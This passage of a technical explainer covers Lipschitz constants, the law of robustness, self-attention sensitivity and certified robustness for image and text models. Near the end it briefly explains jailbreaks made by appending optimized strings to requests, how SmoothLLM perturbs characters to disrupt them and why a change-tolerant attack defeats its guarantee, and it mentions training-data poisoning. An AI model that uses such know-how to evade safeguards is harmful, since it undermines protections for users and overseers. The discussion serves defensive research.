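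Isoperimetry also improves the generalization bound for smooth functions. For N functions with Lipschitz constant Λ, n samples and d input dimensions, the main term in the Rademacher complexity is of order Λ√(ln N/(nd)) instead of the usual √(ln N/n). With Λ = 1 and d = 100, this term is ten times smaller.

### What goes wrong without bounded weights

In the law's proof, each parameter contributes a factor of ln(1 + 60DJ/ε), where D is the diameter of the parameter region and J is the parameter-side Lipschitz constant. For a deep network, J can grow exponentially with the number of layers L, in which case the logarithm grows only linearly. The law then gives a lower bound of order √(nd/(Lp)) on the network's Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke show that L can be replaced by the logarithm of the product bound, which is smaller if training keeps the layer norms small.

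If D is unlimited, a single parameter can be enough to fit many points with a small Lipschitz constant. The parameter selects a function from a list that approximates every function with a given Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke build a three-layer network that works this way, with one adjustable weight that ranges up to 2^(2ᵈ) in absolute value. Given up to 2ᵈ/100 randomly labeled points, with high probability some value of the weight fits at least three quarters of them. The network's Lipschitz constant with respect to the input grows only like d^1.5, while the law with p = 1 would require it to grow exponentially with d. The output changes by at most the change in the weight, so J is 1. The law's proof fails here only because the weight's range is so large that even its logarithm is exponential in d.

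This network uses a complicated activation that Bubeck and Sellke cannot write down explicitly. Two-layer ReLU networks appear to need no limit on their weights. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured the law for two-layer networks with arbitrary weights and Gaussian data. Peter (2026) reports in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* that a July 2026 preprint by Shmalo proves this conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for all continuous piecewise linear activations.

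Other papers relax the assumption about the data. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Wu, Huang and Zhang prove a version for any distribution on a bounded region, but its lower bound loses the factor √d and is of order √(n/p). They also prove a bound of order n^(1/d) that does not depend on the number of parameters. For 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.01. Peter keeps the original rate for distributions with heavier, exponential tails, provided that p times the logarithm is at most about 61n. The guarantee is weaker for much larger models, and Peter constructs distributions for which this is unavoidable.

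### How much the law says about real networks

The law describes how sensitivity scales, but the lower bounds it guarantees are small. Peter's version has explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512. Suppose the 50,601-parameter network from the grid example fits 60,000 coin-flip labels exactly, with inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in 100 dimensions. The law then guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at least about 0.003. A much simpler argument gives a lower bound of about 1.4, because some points with opposite labels are at most about √2 apart.

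Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with experiments, in a discussion they call highly speculative. For MNIST, with its 60,000 training images, they assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150 instead of the 784 pixels. Under the law, robust networks would then need between 1 million and 10 million parameters. In experiments by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, about 100 times as many as robustly trained networks had in 2021.

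The law gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which train only the last layer. By their measure of sensitivity, these models are not robust, however many parameters they have. The law doesn't apply to a model that doesn't fit the noise, for example because training stopped early.

### Learning rates that limit the Lipschitz constant

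The covering argument and the law of robustness both assume a bounded parameter region. In *Step by Step*, Sung, Khalil and colleagues (2025) obtain one by dividing each layer's learning rate by a measure of the current gradient's size, so that step t moves the weight matrix by at most 2Kg(t)/n. Here K is a constant the user chooses, and g is a schedule that may stay constant for a while but must eventually decay fast enough to have a finite sum.

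Each matrix can then move only a limited distance in total, even if training never stops. Its spectral norm is at most its initial value plus that distance, which bounds the product of the layer norms. If three layers start with spectral norm 2 and each can move by at most 0.5, the network's input-side constant is at most 2.5³, or about 15.6. For ten such layers, the limit is about 9,500.

Sung and colleagues use this limit, Λ, to derive a generalization bound. The average of a function with Lipschitz constant Λ differs between two distributions by at most Λ times their Wasserstein distance, the average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. They bound the distance between the training sample and the true distribution by a term that shrinks like n^(−1/d), so the main term of the generalization bound is proportional to

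Λ n^(−1/d).

The bound grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, because Λ does. Λ multiplies this bound directly, whereas only its logarithm enters the covering argument. In high dimensions, the bound also shrinks slowly as n grows, as does Nguwi and Privault's. Even with ten input dimensions, halving the main term takes about 1,000 times as many examples.

The printed proof also appears to contain an error. It sets a free parameter to a value that shrinks as n grows, which makes the stated probability negative for large n. Setting the parameter to √(ln(4M/δ)) instead, where M is the number of layers, restores the claimed probability of 1 − δ and increases Λ somewhat.

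Sung and colleagues prove that gradient descent with such a schedule can still approach a stationary point at the usual 1/√T rate. They do this by choosing K large enough that the limit on the learning rate has no effect during the first T steps. But Λ increases with K, so a longer period of unrestricted training can weaken the Lipschitz guarantee.

In their experiments, tanh networks learned simple test functions from 100 to 2,000 noisy examples. The learning rate began to decay halfway through the 1,000 epochs. Networks trained with a constant learning rate fitted about as well and had similar Lipschitz estimates, so the decay may not have been what kept these networks smooth. Khromov and Singh's networks, trained on a classification task without learning-rate decay, were still becoming more sensitive late in training.

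## Why does self-attention have no global Lipschitz constant?

With fixed weights, fully connected and convolutional layers have finite Lipschitz constants, so the product bound always exists, though it may be loose. Self-attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs because it multiplies its inputs by one another. Similarly, a deep network has no global Lipschitz constant in its weights because the weights multiply one another.

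A transformer turns a text into a sequence of n vectors called tokens, x₁ to xₙ, roughly one for each word or part of a word. For an image, each token represents a small patch. Self-attention replaces every token by a weighted average of all the tokens, transformed by a value matrix V:

fᵢ = V(Pᵢ₁x₁ + Pᵢ₂x₂ + … + Pᵢₙxₙ).

For each i, softmax turns the scores xⱼᵀAxᵢ into attention weights Pᵢⱼ, which are positive and sum to 1 over j. Here A = KᵀQ/√k, where the key matrix K and the query matrix Q are two more weight matrices with k rows each. Transformers usually run several such operations, called heads, in parallel and combine their outputs.

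### A variance in the Jacobian

Suppose token i moves by a small vector e. This changes the score of every token j by xⱼᵀAe. Softmax raises a weight if its score rises by more than the weighted average, so Pᵢⱼ changes by Pᵢⱼ(xⱼ − μᵢ)ᵀAe, where μᵢ is the weighted average of the tokens. Multiplying each of these changes by xⱼ and adding them up gives

CᵢAe, where Cᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ(xⱼ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μᵢ)ᵀ.

Cᵢ is the covariance matrix of a token drawn at random with the attention weights as probabilities. If the tokens are single numbers, it is their variance under those weights. Token i also affects its own output in two smaller ways. It is one of the tokens in the average, which adds Pᵢᵢe, and its score with itself contains xᵢ twice, which adds Pᵢᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)xᵢᵀAᵀe. V then multiplies the total.

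Nothing limits the variance, because tokens can be arbitrarily far apart. Take three scalar tokens, 0, R and −R, with all weight matrices equal to 1. The first token gives every token a score of 0, so all its attention weights are 1/3 and its output is 0. The variance is 2R²/3, and the last of the three terms vanishes because x₁ = 0. The derivative of the first output with respect to its own token is therefore

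2R²/3 + 1/3,

which is about 6.3 for R = 3 and 600 for R = 30.

For R = 30, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 changes its output from 0 to 5.9. At 0.1 the output is 28.4, close to its maximum of 30, and at 0.3 the derivative has dropped to about 0.12. A larger R makes the steep part steeper and narrower.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓₚ norm, provided its weight matrices are not zero. Their proof places one token at zero and spreads out the others, as in the example. Adding biases to the queries and keys doesn't generally make the constant finite, because one can usually choose a token whose query is zero after the bias is added, and that token again attends equally to all the others. When Kim and colleagues searched numerically for inputs with a large Jacobian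 norm, the norm kept growing.

### Attention based on distance

The same paper proposes L2 attention, which replaces the product of two tokens by the distance between them. The attention weight Pᵢⱼ is now proportional to

exp(−‖Qxᵢ − Kxⱼ‖²/√k), with Q = K.

Distant tokens still add to the variance, but their weights shrink exponentially with the square of the distance. In the example, with the weight matrices again equal to 1, the derivative becomes (1 + 4R²e^(−R²))/(1 + 2e^(−R²)). Its maximum is about 1.65, near R = 1.34, and it approaches 1 as R grows.

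The queries and keys have to use the same matrix. If Q = 0 and K = 1, two tokens at R and −R get equal weights for any R, and the derivative of either output with respect to the first token is ½ − R², which is unbounded as R grows. With Q = K, a token's query is always at distance zero from its own key, so the token keeps a large share of its own attention unless many others are nearby.

A long sequence can still raise the variance, because many moderately distant tokens together can outweigh the nearby ones. Kim and colleagues proved that the weighted average of the squared distances, measured in suitable units, is at most the number c that solves

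c e^(c+1) = n − 1.

This is 4.4 for 1,000 tokens and 10.5 for a million. For n tokens, the resulting bound on the Lipschitz constant grows roughly like log n when changes are measured by their largest coordinate, and like √n log n in the Euclidean norm. For a given length, the bound holds for tokens of any size. With 100 to 1,000 scalar tokens, the steepest slopes found by a search were below the coordinate-wise bound but grew with length at about the same rate.

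The guarantee costs some accuracy in small models. Kim and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, with a fixed learning rate. They also tested a contractive version, which divides L2 attention by its bound so that the constant is at most 1. The figures are the best test losses, so lower is better:

| Layers | Standard attention | L2 attention | Contractive L2 attention |
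|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | training failed | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 18 | training failed | 1.034 | 1.031 |

L2 attention performed worse than standard attention in shallower models but matched it at around six layers, and both L2 versions trained stably at depths where standard attention failed. Raising and then decaying the learning rate also helps deep standard transformers train, so the failures don't show that such models need a Lipschitz guarantee. The experiment is also very small by current standards.

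Another variant, scaled cosine similarity attention, rescales queries and keys to a fixed length before comparing them. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* reports that it also has a finite Lipschitz constant.

### When all tokens lie in a ball

Standard attention does have a finite constant if no token is longer than some radius R. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, bound it in the Euclidean norm by

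√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n).

For large R, this grows like R²√n. The R² comes from the variance, which cannot exceed R² inside the ball. The √n appears because one token can influence all n outputs, and if each output moves by 1, the sequence of outputs moves by a Euclidean distance of √n.

Published versions of this bound differ in one factor, which is either n + 1 or 4n + 1. The theorem for ordinary attention has 4n + 1, although its proof in the paper's appendix gives n + 1. The theorem for masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, has n + 1. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, quote 4n + 1 for both. Both factors give valid upper bounds, but 4n + 1 makes the bound nearly twice as large.

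The example with tokens at 0, R and −R shows that the constant can grow like R². It can also grow with sequence length. Suppose one scalar token is at R = 6, all the others are at 3, and the weight matrices equal 1. For each token at 3, the score is 18 for the token at 6 and 9 for every token at 3, so the token at 6 gets e⁹, or about 8,100, times as much weight as any other. Even with 100 tokens at 3, almost all of their attention goes to the token at 6. Moving that token moves each of their 100 outputs about as far as the token itself moves, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 11.

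With 8,100 other tokens, the attention is split evenly between the token at 6 and all the others together. Moving that token now also shifts the attention weights, which multiplies the effect of the move on each output, and the Lipschitz constant is at least 248. In such cases, where the sequence length n is exponential in R², the constant grows as fast as R²√n. The upper bound therefore has the right growth rate, but it is about 5,600 for these values, and its numerical factor is more than 20 times too large here.

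Adding still more tokens at 3 dilutes the attention, and the effect shrinks. This suggests that the constant for a given R cannot keep growing with length, and a bound based on calculations by Geshkovski and colleagues confirms it. For any length, the constant is at most

‖V‖(1 + 3‖A‖R²) e^(2‖A‖R²).

The proof treats the sequence as a probability distribution over tokens and measures changes by the Wasserstein distance. Castin and colleagues show that any bound covering all sequence lengths must grow exponentially in R². Their examples rule out reducing the exponent by more than a factor of 16.

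The exponential bound is too large to be useful in practice. For pretrained BERT and GPT-2, two early language models, R² times the relevant eigenvalue of A is estimated to be on the order of 100 to 1,000. Even at 100, the exponential factor is at least e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, so the √n bound is lower for any real sequence. Dividing attention's output by the exponential bound would guarantee a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but it would also shrink the output to almost zero. Dividing by the √n bound is more promising if the sequence length is fixed, as it often is for images.

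The worst cases are also rare. Castin and colleagues show that when a fixed arrangement of tokens is scaled up, each token's attention concentrates on a single token, except for a set of arrangements of measure zero. The variance then vanishes, and the limit of the Jacobian norm is at most ‖V‖√n, which doesn't depend on R. The example with a token at exactly 0 belongs to the exceptional set. But the constant for the whole ball has to cover the exceptions, and attention in real models usually spreads over several tokens.

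### Measurements on language models

Castin and colleagues also measured the Jacobian norms of attention layers in BERT and GPT-2 on excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. The excerpts had 2 to 100 tokens, with ten excerpts of each length. For 100 tokens of 768 numbers each, the Jacobian has almost six billion entries, so they estimated its norm by power iteration without writing out the full matrix.

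In the BERT models and a randomly initialized GPT-2, the norm grew roughly like n^(1/4), so a text 16 times as long would have about twice the sensitivity. Under the worst-case rate of √n, it would have four times the sensitivity. The norm did grow like √n on artificial inputs built to test that rate. These inputs were like the one with a single token at 6 and the rest at 3, but aligned with an eigenvector of A. For BERT, their token lengths were about the same as in real text. For the random GPT-2, they needed tokens of length 100, compared with an average of 27.7 in real text.

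In pretrained GPT-2, however, growth could be faster than √n. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the norms of the model's token vectors also change with the number of tokens, apparently because of how it encodes positions. The √n rate applies across sequence lengths only if R stays fixed.

All these measurements are sampled values, so they could easily miss a steep region like the one in the three-token example.

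### How concentrated the attention is

The √n bound uses only the size of the tokens and the weights. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, include the attention weights themselves. Their bound on the Jacobian norm at a given input is

‖V‖(‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ maxᵢ ‖S(Pᵢ)‖),

where X is the matrix of all tokens, P is the matrix of attention weights and S(Pᵢ) is the Jacobian of softmax for token i. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest attention weights of a token, the norm of its softmax Jacobian is at most

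p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂).

This is ½ when two tokens share the attention equally, 1/n when all n tokens do, and 0 when one token gets all of it. Attention is therefore most sensitive to a change in the scores when it is split equally between two tokens. On attention weights from a large image transformer, this formula overestimated the softmax norm by 3.5% on average, while a simpler formula based on row sums, 2p₁(1 − p₁), overestimated it by 85%.

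Self-attention can still be sensitive to its input when attention is concentrated. If all n tokens attend only to the same token, the attention matrix P has norm √n, compared with 1 when all attention is uniform. Moving that token can therefore have a large effect even when the attention weights hardly change.

For the tokens 0, R and −R, the bounds compare as follows:

| | R = 3 | R = 30 |
|---|---|---|
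| Actual Jacobian norm | 6.4 | 600 |
| Yudin and colleagues | 13.1 | 1,201 |
| Castin and colleagues, with n + 1 | 31 | 3,118 |
| Exponential bound | 1.8 billion | about 10⁷⁸⁵ |

The comparison favors the bound of Yudin and colleagues because it applies only to this input, while the two bounds below it cover the whole ball. Its value can be very different at other inputs. With R = 30 and the first token at 0.3 instead of 0, it is only 2.4, because almost all attention goes to single tokens. Moving that token back to 0 raises the actual norm to 600. Certifying a region with this bound would require bounding the attention weights throughout the region, just as local methods for ReLU networks first determine which neurons can switch.

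Because ‖X‖² can be as large as nR², the bound grows like n in the worst case, faster than √n. But when the softmax norms are small, it can still be lower than the √n bound. Yudin and colleagues tested 5,000 photographs on the large image transformer, which used 196 tokens per image. On average, their bound was considerably lower than earlier ones, including the √n bound.

They also derive a bound for the whole ball, ‖V‖√n(1 + 2R²‖A‖). This is lower than the bound in the published version of Castin and colleagues' theorem, which has 4n + 1, by a factor of up to 1.7. However, the version with n + 1 gives a slightly lower bound than theirs for long sequences when R²‖A‖ is large.

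The attention weights affect training too. The derivative of the output with respect to the query matrix is at most

(1/√k) ‖V‖ ‖K‖ ‖X‖³ maxᵢ ‖S(Pᵢ)‖,

and swapping the roles of Q and K gives the bound for the key matrix. If the attention of every token is nearly uniform or nearly all on one token, these gradients can become very small and learning may stall. The gradient for V does not have to vanish, because its bound does not contain the softmax Jacobian.

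Yudin and colleagues turned the softmax formula into a training penalty called JaSMin. Its basic version penalizes the logarithm of p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) for the most sensitive token in each head. If the penalty keeps this quantity below 0.09, for example, each token's largest attention weight must be below 0.1 or above 0.9. A second version compares the largest weights with the k-th largest, which encourages a token to spread its attention over at least k others.

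They fine-tuned an image transformer on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, and measured its accuracy under two attacks. PGD changes the image step by step to raise the loss, and AutoAttack combines several stronger methods. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 4/255 and 2/255 of its range, respectively:

| Training | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.1% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
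| Penalty on the norms of Q, K and V | 90.1% | 12.6% | 3.1% |
| JaSMin, basic version | 88.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| JaSMin, spread over 10 tokens | 91.1% | 15.5% | 2.5% |

JaSMin also lowered the Jacobian norm of the model (excluding its first layer) at the test images, while the penalty on the matrices hardly changed its average. This supports the idea that attention weights matter for sensitivity. But the resulting models are still far from robust, since AutoAttack succeeds against each of them on more than 96% of images.

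### Does it help that real inputs are bounded?

Meyer and colleagues argue that restricting tokens to a ball is not a significant limitation in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite. A language model stores one vector for each entry in its finite vocabulary, so the length of the longest vector determines the radius R for the first layer.

A finite vocabulary actually allows a much better bound than the ball does. If two different entries are always at least a distance s apart, two different sequences of the same length are too. Each output of attention has length at most ‖V‖R and so can change by at most 2‖V‖R. The ratio between the changes in output and input is therefore at most

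2√n ‖V‖R/s.

With three tokens and the vocabulary 0, 30 and −30, this is 3.5, although the derivative at the sequence 0, 30, −30 is about 600. The function is steep in a region around 0 that is too narrow to contain any other vocabulary entry.

This bound covers only the replacement of whole tokens in the first layer. It does not cover small continuous changes, such as those an optimizer makes when it tunes a prompt as a list of vectors. Later layers also receive mixtures of tokens, which can be very close together, so s may be tiny there. With image patches, s may be tiny even in the first layer, because neighboring pixel values are close together.

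For continuous changes, restricting the tokens to a ball of radius R guarantees that a Lipschitz constant exists, but the constant may be large. Kim and colleagues made this point about bounded inputs in general, and added that each layer's inputs lie in a different region, which depends on the weights of earlier layers. Passing tokens through a sigmoid would confine them to a known region but could make gradients vanish. Most transformers normalize the tokens before attention, so the normalization's parameters limit R.

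Whether a large Lipschitz constant L matters depends on how it is used. Meyer and colleagues prove that the number of input–output pairs a prompt can teach a fixed transformer grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. This limit depends on L only through its logarithm, as in the grid argument for generalization. If the token vectors are 100 times as long as the allowed error, raising L from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ less than doubles the limit.

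Their other result limits the number of pairs for prompts of any length, but the limit includes L raised to the power of the token dimension. With 768 dimensions, the limit is around 10⁹⁹⁹ pairs even if L times the token radius is only 10.

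## Can a whole transformer be given a useful bound?

A transformer alternates attention layers with small feed-forward networks that process each token separately. If the tokens stay in a ball, every layer has a finite Lipschitz constant, and the product of these constants is a certified upper bound for the whole model. For ordinary transformers, this product is far too large to be useful. Researchers have obtained small bounds by constraining the weights during training, which lowers accuracy, or by leaving attention out.

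### Residual connections

Each attention or feed-forward block adds its output to its input, so a block with Lipschitz constant c contributes a factor of up to 1 + c. A 12-layer transformer has 24 such blocks. If c is 1 for every block, the bound is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The bound is exact if every block returns its input unchanged, because each addition then doubles the signal. If every block returns −x instead, the transformer's output is always zero and its true Lipschitz constant is 0, but the bound is still 17 million.

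A weighted average avoids this growth. With N blocks, each residual connection computes

(1 − 1/N) · x + (1/N) · block(x),

which contributes a factor of at most 1 + (c − 1)/N. All N blocks together then contribute at most e^(c−1). For c = 1 the bound is 1 at any depth, and for c = 2 it stays below 2.72. But c has to be small, and the constant of an attention block grows with the size of the tokens it receives.

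### Layer normalization

Most transformers normalize every token before it enters a block. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the token's coordinates and divides by √(v + ε), where v is their variance and ε is a small stabilizing term. It then applies a learned scale and shift.

Leaving these aside, a normalized token with 768 coordinates has length at most √768, about 27.7, however long it was before normalization. Attention applied to normalized tokens therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs with a given number of tokens.

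However, the normalization itself can be steep. Its slope is 1/√(v + ε), where v is the variance of the token's coordinates. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the slope is about 1 for a variance of 1, 95 for a variance of 0.0001, and 316 when all the coordinates are equal. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that without ε, the slope grows without limit as the variance approaches zero.

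A bound that holds for all inputs must use the value 316, even if real tokens never come close to having equal coordinates. If each block has constant 1 after normalization, 24 blocks give 317²⁴, or about 10⁶⁰. The bound for real attention blocks is larger. For 1,000 tokens of norm 27.7 and matrices V and A of norm 1, the published version of Castin and colleagues' √n bound, which contains the term 4n + 1, is about 84,000. Multiplying by 316 gives about 27 million per attention block, and twelve such blocks give about 10⁸⁹.

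Some arguments only need the Lipschitz constant to be finite, however large. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) shows layer by layer that a whole transformer, including normalization, is Lipschitz on bounded inputs. Meyer and colleagues use the same property to derive limits on what a transformer can learn from a prompt, but they leave normalization out of their model.

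### Limiting the weights during training

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, removed layer normalization and limited the weights instead. They used weighted residual connections, divided the GELU activation by its maximum slope, and capped the size of the input token vectors. They also divided the attention scores by the query and key dimension d instead of the usual √d.

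They measure a change in the input by the largest root mean square (RMS) change of any token. If no query, key or value has an RMS above q, k or v respectively, the core attention operation then has a Lipschitz constant of at most

max(1, v · max(q, k)).

This bound does not depend on sequence length because it uses only the change in the token that changes most. A Euclidean bound adds up the changes of all tokens, so it grows with length. If q, k and v are at most 1, the constant is 1.

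Whether weight decay bounds the spectral norm of a weight matrix depends on the optimizer. Muon makes the singular values of each update roughly equal, so a step with learning rate η raises the matrix's spectral norm by at most about η. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies the norm by 1 − λη at each step. The two effects balance when the norm is 1/λ, so with λ = 0.1 the norm can never grow beyond 10. AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, has no such limit on the spectral norm of its updates, so weight decay does not guarantee a bound.

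*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses this balance to derive a product bound that holds throughout training. With λ = 0.1, ten layers would still give a bound of about 10¹⁰. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) notes that layerwise Lipschitz conditions already assume weights of limited size, which is a reason to build the limit into the optimizer. The optimizer then keeps the parameters in a bounded region, so this no longer has to be assumed.

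Newhouse and colleagues also designed a more selective constraint for Muon, the spectral soft cap. It replaces each singular value x with y = x − αx³, and then replaces y with y + αy³. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 2 shrinks to 1.37, 1 shrinks only to 0.97, and 0.1 hardly changes. The method needs only matrix multiplications, because odd polynomials of a matrix act directly on its singular values. Newhouse and colleagues proved that a suitable α keeps the spectral norm below any chosen limit.

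### Accuracy and bounds

The constraints worked well on small models. A transformer with 2 million parameters, trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works, reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a public baseline, although that baseline may not have been well tuned. Another model with a bound of about 6 reached a loss of 1.20.

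Internet text was much harder. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million parameters, starting from a highly optimized version of GPT-2. In the table, the weight limit is the largest allowed spectral norm, rescaled to match the RMS measure. LipsFormer is an earlier Lipschitz design for image transformers, which they adapted to text:

| Model | Certified bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
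|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 61 |
| Weight limit 1, spectral normalization | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight limit 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight limit 8, spectral normalization | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| Weight limit 16, spectral normalization | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

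The last model needed four times as many training tokens to match the baseline. Without weight constraints, the modified architecture failed to train, so the constraints replace normalization in keeping training stable.

### Does 10²⁶⁴ describe the model or the method?

This number is so large mostly because of how it is calculated. The calculation bounds the size of the activations in every layer, then uses those bounds to bound the slope of attention. With all weight matrices at the limit of 16, the activation bound grows by a factor of about 47 per layer and reaches about 10¹⁸ before the last attention block. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation was 160.

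The slope bound for attention contains the square of the activation bound, because the slope bound multiplies values by queries or keys. Multiplying the slope bounds of all the blocks gives about 10²⁷⁴, close to the published figure. Growth in the activation bound accounts for about 221 of the 274 factors of ten.

Replacing the activation bound with the measured maximum, a token RMS of 160, would still give about 10¹⁰⁶ under the same formulas, which is too large to be useful. The remaining looseness comes from multiplying worst cases across layers, as in any product bound. Newhouse and colleagues left tighter methods, such as semidefinite programming, to future work.

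They read the small activations as a sign that their model operates far from the worst case. Small activations are good evidence that the activation bound is loose, but weak evidence about the slope. For example, sin(1000x) never exceeds 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. They report no sampled slopes for the language models, so the true Lipschitz constants could be moderate or very large.

The bound of 10²⁶⁴ also covers arbitrarily small changes to the token vectors, which a user who types text cannot make. If only whole tokens can be replaced, the activation bound is enough to give a smaller figure. The final activations have an RMS of at most about 10²⁰, so any two differ by an RMS of at most about 2 × 10²⁰. If the vectors of any two vocabulary entries differ by an RMS of at least 0.1, the change in the final activations, before the layer that computes the scores, is at most about 2 × 10²¹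 times the change in the input. This bound is more than 240 orders of magnitude lower, but it is still useless as a certificate.

### Attention that cannot amplify changes

Attention layers can also be designed to have a small Lipschitz constant. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) builds its layers from gradient steps. If φ is a convex function with smoothness constant β and η is at most 2/β, the step from x to x − η∇φ(x) never increases the distance between two inputs. The stability argument for gradient descent uses the same fact.

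The paper proves a universal approximation theorem for such transformers that does not depend on the number of tokens. The theorem shows only that good approximations exist, and training may not find them.

As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification.

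### The largest certified models

Lipschitz certification has reached billions of parameters in image models without attention. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a classifier whose operations all have Lipschitz constants of at most 1. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve all distances. To combine information from different parts of an image, the network shifts some of its channels by one position, which also preserves distances. They prove that, with wraparound at the edges, the only single-channel convolutions that preserve distances are shifts, possibly with a change of sign.

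Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which no change within the given Euclidean distance can alter the predicted class. The results are for ImageNet, and Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models for the two distances:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy / certified at 36/255 | Accuracy / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
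| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At distance 1, the largest model certifies 8 percentage points more than LiResNet. At the smaller distance, it is only half a point ahead of BRONet, which has 23 times fewer parameters but was trained with extra data. Even a distance of 1 is small, since spreading it evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input changes each value by 0.0026, less than one of 255 brightness steps.

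In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding depth helped up to about 64 layers.

A certificate's validity also depends on the arithmetic used to compute it. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier that declared a model robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images, although attacks succeeded within the certified distance. Power iteration can cause such errors because it approaches the spectral norm from below, which makes the certified radius too large. In Newhouse and colleagues' language models, two rounds of power iteration let some weight norms exceed their limit by about 10%. LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers and approximate updates, so its guarantee depends on how close the matrices stay to orthogonal.

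### Adding noise to the input

Randomized smoothing can certify an existing transformer without bounding its layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. If the two most common classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂ under the noise, the vote cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)),

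where Ψ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

This is also a Lipschitz argument. Brau and colleagues explain that applying Ψ⁻¹ to a smoothed class probability gives a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ, however steep the original model is. The guarantee covers the vote, not the original model. It holds only at a chosen confidence level, because the probabilities are estimated from samples, and each certificate requires many runs of the model.

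### What certificates for text cover

A small radius around a text's token vectors may contain no other text, so a useful certificate for text has to measure distance in edits. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) defines this distance as the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another.

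Hidden layers contain vectors instead of characters, so edit distance has to be extended to sequences of vectors. Replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them, and inserting or deleting a vector adds its length. Each convolutional layer has a simple Lipschitz bound in this distance, and the product of these bounds limits how much one edit can change the margin between two classes. If one edit changes the margin by at most 1, two edits cannot change a prediction that has a margin of 2.5.

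On AG-News, a dataset of news articles in four categories, their classifier had a certified accuracy of 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. Certification took a single run of the model and was at least 10,000 times faster than earlier methods.

The theorem covers convolutional classifiers, not transformers. Earlier verification methods can handle transformers, but only against attacks that replace words with synonyms from a fixed list.

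For chatbots, existing certificates rely on random changes to the prompt. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) studies SmoothLLM, a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce forbidden answers. Many attacks append an optimized string to a request, and SmoothLLM randomly changes some of the prompt's characters to disrupt that string. The certificate assumes that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters of the string have changed. An attack that tolerates such changes violates this assumption.

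Generated text adds another difficulty, because each token depends on all the previous ones. A certificate for the tenth token that assumes the first nine are fixed becomes invalid if an attacker can change any of them. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) makes this point about attackers who tamper with training data. Its certificates cover specific harmful outputs, from single tokens to phrases and multi-turn conversations, and are based on the votes of an ensemble instead of a Lipschitz constant.

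### Generalization bounds for transformers

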